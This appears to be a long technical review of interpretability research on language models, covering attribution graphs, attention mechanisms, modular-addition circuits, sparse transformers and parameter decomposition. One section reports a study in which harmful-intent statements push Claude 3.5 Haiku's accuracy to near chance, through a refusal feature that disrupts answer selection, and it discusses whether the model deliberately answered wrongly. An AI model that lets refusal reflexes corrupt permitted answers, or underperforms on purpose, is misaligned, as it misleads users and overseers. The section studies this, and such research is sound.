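The design of their interventions also favours agreement with the graph. They hold the altered features' outputs fixed over a range of layers and let the network respond only after that range. Within the range, other features have to change as the graph predicts, so only later effects can contradict it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues usually alter several features at once, try different ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They also keep the attention shares fixed during these experiments.

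### A rhyme chosen in advance

Some of the computation that leads to a word happens well before the model writes it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the second line.

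These features also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted a comparison, which helped produce "like", and suppressing them made the model write a line leading up to "habit". In 25 other poems, injecting a planned word at the line break made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. Steering at any other token in the couplet did not affect the last word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

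### How far to trust a graph

The graphs' developers find them satisfactory on about a quarter of prompts, and even then the published explanations cover only a small fraction of the mechanism. An experienced reader can see the main steps within ten minutes but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, and checking it takes longer.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested many graphs together. When they disabled one feature and measured the change in a later one, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They then made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The mismatch grew with every further layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged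 much more than their directions. A graph is therefore better evidence of which features affect which others, and over short distances, than of how large a distant effect would be.

The method fails completely on some prompts. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, but almost every node at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Graphs can also miss causes that consist of a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default and suppressed by familiar names. When Haiku wrongly treats a question as one it can answer, part of the explanation is that these features are inactive, but a graph normally contains only active ones. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about a famous person with prompts about an unknown one.

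The features may also be narrower than their labels. A true "say during" feature would be active on every prompt that Haiku completes with "during", but the researchers wrote twelve such prompts and found no feature active on all of them.

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computation, though not on the scale of training a language model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software that lets other researchers build these graphs for popular open models.

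### Explaining where attention heads look

The largest gap in the original method comes from freezing the attention shares. A graph can show that a head carried information from one word to another, but it doesn't explain why the head attended to that information. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this made their graphs "essentially useless".

One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. This shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the prompt contains "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting question. Researchers had already answered that question for very small transformers by studying induction heads, so in this respect the new method explained less than the earlier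 work.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, both of which are linear in the residual stream. If the stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i\sum_j f_i\,g_j\,\big(W_Q u_i\big)\cdot\big(W_K v_j\big)+\text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

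Here $f_i$ and $u_i$ are the strength and direction of a feature at the attending position, and $g_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at a position it might attend to. The formula omits the constant scaling factor and the adjustment for position that some models apply to queries and keys. Researchers can list the feature pairs that raised or lowered the score most.

Tracing a prediction also requires knowing which attention heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes through heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each edge passes through at most one head in sequence. But edges through an MLP are then no longer exact sums. They measure only how sensitive one feature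 was to another at the activations on that prompt.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the pairs reveal two stages. At "Sally", some heads attend to the previous word because a feature for first names matches a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and they record that this word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because they respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the most important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts. They had to change 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

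The same analysis revealed an unexpected mechanism. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and another group does so if they clash. The model doesn't seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped to check whether 18+5=23.

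A sum of pairs explains a single score, but how much a head attends to a position also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A position with a score of 2 gets 0.79 of the attention when two other positions score 0, but only 0.12 if one of those scores rises to 4. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs at every position, but they have no automatic way to identify which ones kept a head from attending elsewhere.

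### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues used this method to study a case where a model gives wrong answers to questions it can answer. Their preliminary results appeared in Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates*. They collected 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement that the user intended to do harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly without these statements, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they were included.

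The model still seemed to distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, since a feature that marks correct answers was more active on the correct option in 93% of cases. But the attention heads that normally select the answer no longer attended reliably to the correct option, which didn't fit the explanation that they had chosen correctly and a late layer had reversed the choice.

The feature pairs suggested interference inside those heads. Harmful phrases in the options activated harm-detection features, which entered the keys. The query contained a feature that is usually active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers something else. In a typical answer-selecting head, this pair lowered the attention score much more than a random pair would (3.4 standard deviations below the average). The usual pairs that favour the correct option were still present, but this pair worked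 against them.

Suppressing this one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is good evidence that it acts through attention. Suppressing the paired harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, though boosting it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread across many features, and they found that error terms also interact with the refusal feature.

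An accuracy of 48.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that consistently identified the right answer and chose the other one would score near zero. The result looks more like a refusal mechanism disrupting answer selection than the model deliberately giving wrong answers. However, an average can't rule out that it did so on some questions. The statements didn't affect the base model, which hadn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. The researchers don't know whether that later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

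### Why an attribution graph is not a computational graph

An attribution graph would record only how strongly its nodes influenced one another on one prompt, even if it included all the reasons the model attended where it did. A computational graph also specifies the function that turns each node's inputs into its value, so anyone could calculate the output for different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explaining an attribution graph therefore differs from explaining a computational graph.

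Suppose a node has two inputs, both equal to 2, and its value is 4. It might add them or multiply them. For gated neurons, which multiply two readings, Arora and colleagues use a rule that divides the credit for a product equally. Under this rule, both edges have a weight of 2 whether the node adds or multiplies, so the two attribution graphs are identical. But if one input falls to 0, the node's value will be 2 if it adds and 0 if it multiplies, and we can't tell which from the graph.

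Transcoder features avoid this ambiguity because their function is known. Each feature adds up its edges and applies a threshold. But the network's own MLP layers have a different form from the transcoder. Bushnaq and colleagues think this difference makes it hard to relate the explanation to the network's parameters, edit those parameters predictably, or know how the network will behave on other kinds of text.

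The graph also relies on numbers that it can't compute. Its attention shares and error terms were recorded when Haiku ran on the Dallas prompt, and it leaves out the California features because they were inactive in that run. If someone changes "Dallas" to "Oakland", the old graph therefore doesn't give "Sacramento". Researchers have to run Haiku on the new prompt to get new values, and that run already produces the answer.

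Ameisen and colleagues tried to get beyond single prompts by calculating the connections between transcoder features from weights alone. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. Weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features were active together made the strongest connections much easier to interpret. But if one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so the weighting removes a connection that matters.

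### Tracing tokens in the model's own units

Oskin (2026) traces single tokens through the model's own units, without a substitute. Each unit, or component, is either an MLP neuron or a channel of an attention head, which is one of the numbers the head computes before it writes to the residual stream. Most of the experiments use a model that Oskin trained with the GPT-2 small architecture, which has 46,080 components.

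The study found that, for a typical prediction, 53 components carry 90% of the net contribution to the predicted token's logit, and removing the 13 largest contributors changes the prediction. For such a prediction, a set of eight components is enough for the model to output the same token when every other component at the last position is set to zero. Eight random components were not enough for any of the 115 predictions tested, and the eight largest contributors were enough for only 7%.

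The figure of 53 uses the net contribution as its total, and other totals give far larger counts. Suppose one component adds 4 to a logit, a hundred add 0.1 each, and another hundred subtract 0.1 each. The net contribution is 4, and one component is enough to reach 90% of it. The positive contributions add up to 14, and it takes 87 components to reach 90% of that. The absolute values add up to 24, and it takes 177 components to reach 90% of that. For the same predictions in Oskin's model, the count is 53 using the net contribution, 11,974 using the positive contributions, and 23,971 using the absolute values.

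The removal experiments partly support Oskin's view that the opposing contributions are a by-product, because removing the top contributors changes predictions, while removing the same number of components at random rarely does. But the experiments show that a component's contribution is a poor measure of its effect. Removing the top components lowered the logit by only 42% to 50% of the amount they contributed, because the remaining components partly compensated.

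The set of eight doesn't account for the whole prediction, because the rest of the network still works normally at all earlier positions and the attention channels in the set bring in the results. In twelve models trained by others, the sets that were enough at the last position had between two and 16 components. Tracing a prediction all the way back involved 1% to 3% of the model's components, which would be roughly 460 to 1,400 in a model with 46,080.

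The search also requires the right token in advance, because each step checks whether the model still outputs it. And the set it finds isn't unique. When Oskin started the search from random components, it usually succeeded again, but a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets had no components in common. Either set in such a pair can produce the token on its own, and both are present in the intact model, so this test can't determine which one the model relied on.

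Even a small set can be hard to interpret. In one example, the model continues "When everything is going well then you just" with "have". A neuron in the last layer makes sense, because it fires after words like "still" and "only" and promotes "have", "has" and "had". But several members of the set depend on an attention channel in an early layer that responds to "national" and promotes "interpreter", among other things. Oskin finds that about three quarters of what drives a neuron can't be named with words in the model's vocabulary, because it consists of concepts that the model builds internally.

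## Has any network been explained completely from its weights?

An attribution graph explains a model's output on a single prompt, but an explanation of the weights could cover all prompts. Nobody has explained a whole language model this way. Researchers have come closest with tiny networks that perform a single task, and with single mechanisms inside somewhat larger networks.

### Induction heads

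Elhage and colleagues worked out the standard example in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose a text mentions "Lake Como" and later reaches the word "Lake" again. Two heads, one in each layer, make the model predict "Como":

1. At "Como", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the position just before it and adds a vector for "Lake" to the residual stream.
2. At the second "Lake", an induction head in the second layer computes a query for "Lake". This matches the key at "Como", because that position now contains the "Lake" vector from step 1.
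3. The induction head copies "Como" to the current position and raises its logit.

The second head depends on the first because the embedding of "Como" doesn't encode that the word came after "Lake". Researchers call this K-composition because one head's output is used to compute another head's keys.

Without MLPs, one can find this mechanism by multiplying weight matrices. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, and let the superscripts 1 and 2 mark the previous-token head and the induction head. If the current token is $a$, the induction head's attention score for a position that comes right after token $b$ contains the term

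$$(W_Q^{2}\,e_a)\cdot(W_K^{2}\,W_O^{1}W_V^{1}\,e_b).$$

Calculating it for every pair of tokens $a$ and $b$ gives a table. In an induction head, the entries where $a$ and $b$ are the same token are much larger than the rest. A second table, with entries $U_t\cdot(W_O^{2}W_V^{2}e_c)$, shows how much attending to token $c$ raises the logit of token $t$. Its large entries are those where $t=c$, so the head copies the token it attends to.

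Neither table depends on a prompt, so the mechanism should work on any repeated sequence, even a meaningless one. Elhage and colleagues found that it does for repeated sequences of random tokens. The explanation still covers only a pair of heads, and other heads also change the logits.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known attempt to explain a whole network concerns addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on this task. The network takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and outputs its answer at the equals sign. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and at first only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training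 data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

The network adds roughly as a clock does, by turning numbers into angles. For a frequency $k$, let $w=2\pi k/113$. The embedding represents the number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs according to the identities

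$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

To score a candidate answer $c$, the output weights use a third identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

This last step is linear, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed weights. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.

With only one frequency, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. At $k=14$, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps is almost a full turn of 113. The network widens the gap by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer 8 too high would score about 1.4.

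Much of the evidence comes directly from the weights. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding gives a table of how much each neuron raises each of the 113 logits. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each of the five frequencies, reproduce this table with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. Each wave corresponds to one direction in the neurons' activations, and $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$ explains 93% to 98% of the variance along that direction.

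The ablations support this account and show that the ten directions are both sufficient and necessary. When Nanda and colleagues kept only those ten directions of the MLP's activations, the loss halved, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000012. When they removed the ten directions and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers (4.73). Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed performance, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Since keeping only the ten directions lowered the loss, the network must also contain a little activity that the explanation leaves out and that makes its predictions slightly worse.

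The explanation also helped clarify why the network improved suddenly during training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed using only the five frequencies, and found that the circuit formed gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came as training removed the memorised answers.

The explanation still doesn't show how the MLP multiplies two activations. The identities for $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ require this, but an MLP neuron can only apply a fixed curve to a weighted sum. Nanda and colleagues showed that most neurons behave like simple products of waves, and replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that this describes the MLP's inputs and outputs but doesn't explain how the layer turns one into the other.

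### A different algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks often learn different algorithms. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that the network gave both numbers equal weight, it learned another method, which they called the Pizza.

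A Pizza network also places numbers on circles, but it then averages the two points. The midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

so it lies on a line through the centre whose angle depends only on the sum. The MLP doubles that angle, and the score for answer $c$ becomes

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

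The first factor creates a weakness that the Clock doesn't have. If $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and every answer scores near zero. Using several circles solves this, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. One Pizza network answered only 32.8% of pairs correctly with a single circle, but answered every pair correctly with all six.

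Both kinds of network can reach 100% accuracy, so accuracy can't distinguish them, but their logits differ. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. They also varied how much the network could use attention. Strong attention made the Clock more likely, while weak attention and wider layers made the Pizza more likely.

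The Clock and Pizza algorithms don't cover all the solutions that networks learn for modular addition. In one set of experiments, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged numbers on clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of a single, more abstract algorithm. That may be true, but finding out which weights do what still requires analyzing each network.

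*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why training produces these waves in a two-layer network without attention. It describes a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which frequencies that happen to start with favourable random weights come to dominate during training.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

All the tests so far leave room for judgement about how good an approximation has to be. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggest a stricter test, using the explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number. Running the network on every possible input would prove this without an explanation, but that proof is extremely long. A good explanation should make a much shorter proof possible. The proof has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves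 out, so a poor explanation gives a weak guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that this test rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

The test case was a transformer with one attention head and no MLP that receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49.

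Checking all 16.8 million sequences takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the attention head's structure to show that the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. This proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation and guarantee less. One takes about $2^{21}$ operations and guarantees 70.2%. Some parts of the calculation hardly change when one of the numbers changes, so the proof can use their exact average and a worst-case bound for only the small variation. Without this step, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%, so knowing more about the network gave a tighter bound here for about the same amount of work.

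The main obstacle is unstructured noise in the weights. The table that determines the head's attention is a product of several matrices, and almost all of it reflects one pattern, "attend to larger numbers", which is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But if each matrix is also simplified to its main pattern, the proof has to allow for the worst way in which the small leftovers could combine. This worst case is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

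A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each of four matrices contains an error that reads one random direction in a 32-dimensional space and writes another. Where two matrices meet, the direction written by the first and the direction read by the second typically overlap by about 0.18, but without information about these directions, a proof must allow for an overlap of 1. The matrices meet in three places, so the worst case is about 180 times the typical one. Larger networks have many more such places. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up, and suggest that researchers may have to accept guarantees about typical cases.

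Yip and colleagues used the same standard to explain how the MLP works in Pizza networks. Each neuron responds to a wave with a particular phase $\phi$ and writes a wave with twice that phase. Adding up many such neurons approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\operatorname{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The neurons together perform numerical integration, with each neuron contributing one rectangle to the area under a curve. The sum produces the angle-doubling that the Pizza algorithm requires, without any neuron having to multiply.

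In the main network they studied, this approximation was off by 3% to 5%. The error bound they could prove without trying every input was much larger, at 48% to 70%, though any bound below 100% still gives some information about the network. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires.

They also found that the Pizza description was incomplete. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their main network's logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. The network's neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice the first, which makes up for the Pizza's weakness when the two numbers lie opposite each other. Researchers had studied these networks for more than a year, and many thought they understood them well.

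### Language models with most weights at zero

Language models are much more complex than a network that adds two numbers, so researchers at OpenAI tried training ones that are easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

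They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that still performs well when every other unit is fixed at its average over the training data. Each unit is something like a single neuron or one channel of an attention head, and each connection between units is a single nonzero weight.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 units and nine connections:

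1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal in its keys. Its query at the last token is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal to the last token. A positive value raises the logit of the double mark, and a negative value raises that of the single mark.

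The researchers also found that disabling the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact severely harms performance. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary (dense) model that predicts text equally well. Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* contrasts them with Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John sentences, in which each of the 26 heads has 64 channels.

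Another circuit counts how deeply Python lists are nested, which determines whether the model writes one closing bracket or two. One attention head marks opening brackets and averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. An extra opening bracket in a comment also caused the model to make mistakes. Predicting new mistakes is much better evidence for an explanation than reproducing the behaviour that researchers used to find it.

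Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the strongest models. Making a model sparser reduces its ability. Larger sparse models are more capable and have simpler circuits, but Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple.

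They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training it alongside maps that translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but they offer a possible way to use sparse models without replacing dense ones.

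### Do the small circuits describe the original model?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with new models trained on children's stories. As in the original experiment, sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But searching for a small circuit can create a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use.

The most striking evidence comes from a nonsense task. Drori searched for a circuit that outputs "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, where the natural word would be "he" or "she". About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10, so the method does find smaller circuits for real behaviour, but it shouldn't find a good circuit for the nonsense task at all.

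In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when the genders were the same, as one would expect if they chose the opposite of the second name's gender. The original model was right on 81% of the same-gender sentences, so it must have been doing something else.

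Drori mostly replaced the missing units with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues also checked three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The criticism therefore applies less to the quotation-mark circuit than to circuits that researchers accept only because they are small and accurate. It also concerns the search method and doesn't show that sparse training is a mistake.

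### What a single weight is for

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things in other tasks. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and only nine belong to the circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore asks whether it is possible to describe briefly when a single weight matters, across all the text a model was trained on.

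The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places. To score a function, the researchers restored the weight only where the function was true, then only where it was false. Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss by 100 units. If restoring it where the function is true lowers the loss by 90 units, and restoring it where the function is false lowers it by 5, the score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.05, which is 0.90. The researchers accepted a description only if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

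One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that seems to simply detect numbers has separate input weights for numbers with one, two and three digits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give a headline figure of 12% to 31% of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but the share depends on how strictly they test the descriptions:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
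|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the last column, a description counts only if its average score on ten new samples is reliably high. A conference abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which match the middle column. The strictest test gives lower percentages but separates sparse from dense models much more clearly.

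The absolute numbers also vary by up to about 30 percentage points with the language model that writes the descriptions, and they depend on what the functions can express. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the eight tokens before it. Some of the remaining weights may therefore have simple roles that the functions couldn't describe. Even a successful description shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

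### How complete each explanation is

Judged by the tests for an explanation set out earlier, each of these cases is strong in a different respect:

| Case | What it covers | Tests it does well on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Two heads, on any repeated text | Matches the intermediate steps; works on new inputs | The rest of the network |
| Addition modulo 113 | A whole network, on every input | Sufficient and necessary; matches most intermediate steps | How the neurons multiply waves |
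| Largest of four numbers | A whole network, on every input | Short, with a guaranteed accuracy | A short account of the copying step and the noise |
| Closing a string | 12 units, on one task | Sufficient and necessary; very short | What the same units do elsewhere |
| Single weights | 10% to 15% of nonzero weights, on ordinary text | Works on new text | What each weight computes |

A network trained to add modulo 113 comes closest to being completely explained, and Yip and colleagues' work on Pizza networks suggests that even the step missing from that explanation can be understood. But these networks have only one layer, and the researchers could recognise the waves in them because mathematicians already understood the task, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how to continue an ordinary sentence.

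In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao is optimistic that researchers could eventually produce an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Gao also acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so they have to measure progress with weaker ones.

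## Can the weights of an ordinary language model be read?

Sparse training makes weights easier to read by changing how the model learns. Parameter decomposition instead takes an ordinary, already trained model and rewrites its weight matrices as sums of simple pieces. Ideally, each piece does one job and the model needs only a few of them on any token. In spring 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues became the first to do this for every layer of a language model. The strictest requirement of their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), rules out the lookup table described earlier.

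### Rank-one pieces and causal importance

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta.$$

Each term $u_cv_c^{\top}$ is a subcomponent. Given an input $x$, it multiplies the direction $u_c$ by $v_c\cdot x$ and adds the result to the matrix's output. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. The number of subcomponents, $C$, can be larger than the number of rows or columns, so the decomposition can represent mechanisms in superposition.

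Countless sums of this form give the same matrix. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix is the sum of one piece for the horizontal axis and one for the vertical axis, but any other pair of perpendicular axes also works. VPD chooses between such sums based on which pieces the model does not need on each token.

Every subcomponent has a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there. A value of 0 means that removing it, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. Measuring this directly would take far too many runs, so a second network learns to predict the values from the model's activations. To check the predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

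$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^{\top},\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1.$$

If $g_c=1$, the mask is 1 whatever $r_c$ is. If $g_c=0$, the mask equals $r_c$ and can take any value from 0 to 1. The remainder has its own mask, and its importance is always 0, so the model should work without it. VPD runs the model with the masked matrices and measures the KL divergence from the original model's output.

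Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to reduce five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | The important subcomponents suffice in a typical case |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes under the most damaging masks an optimiser can find | The others are removable in almost any combination |
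| Importance minimality | High importance values | Few subcomponents matter on each token |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that matter on many tokens | One subcomponent doesn't do several unrelated jobs |
| Remainder penalty | A large $\Delta$ | The subcomponents add up to nearly the original matrix |

Without the importance penalty, the second network could mark everything as important, and every mask would be 1.

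The frequency penalty is needed because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix. Suppose a subcomponent matters on 1,000 tokens in a batch, half of them for one reason and half for another. Splitting it in two leaves the total importance at 1,000. But the frequency penalty grows like $s\log_2(1+s)$, where $s$ is the number of tokens on which a subcomponent matters. It is about 9,970 for the single subcomponent and 8,970 for the pair, so minimizing the penalty favors separating the two mechanisms.

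### What the two earlier versions lacked

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) first proposed decomposing parameters this way in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They reasoned that training builds a network's mechanisms into its weights, so a mechanism should be a part of those weights, even if it is spread across many neurons and layers. For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, some change to its weights should erase that fact without affecting its output on unrelated text.

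Their method worked on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, but it was impractical for larger networks. Each component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components took a thousand times the memory. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many components should be active on an input, and the results were good only if they chose well. The method used gradients to estimate which components mattered, but gradients can poorly predict what happens when a component is removed.

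*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) solved these problems with rank-one subcomponents, learned importance values and random masks. The method recovered the known mechanisms in the same toy networks and in two harder ones. However, it didn't use an adversary to find damaging masks, and random masks can miss rare combinations that do a lot of damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model without the adversarial loss, an adversary could find masks that damaged the output more than random ones did. VPD adds the adversarial loss and the frequency penalty.

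### A decomposition of a four-layer model

The test model has 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They decomposed 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million of the weights, and left out the embedding and unembedding.

The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, matter at a given token position. The original model's loss on new text is 2.71. With every subcomponent fully on and only the remainder missing, the loss is 2.72. It is 2.84 with random masks, 2.94 when only subcomponents with an importance above 0 are kept, and 3.02 when only those above 0.5 are kept.

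The first figure shows that the model's predictions depend on almost nothing in the remainder. The others show how much worse the model predicts without the supposedly irrelevant parts. A loss of 2.94 corresponds to only about 12% of the original model's pretraining compute. That is close to the 10% for the GPT-4 autoencoder, but the autoencoder replaced the activations of one layer, while the replacement here covers all four.

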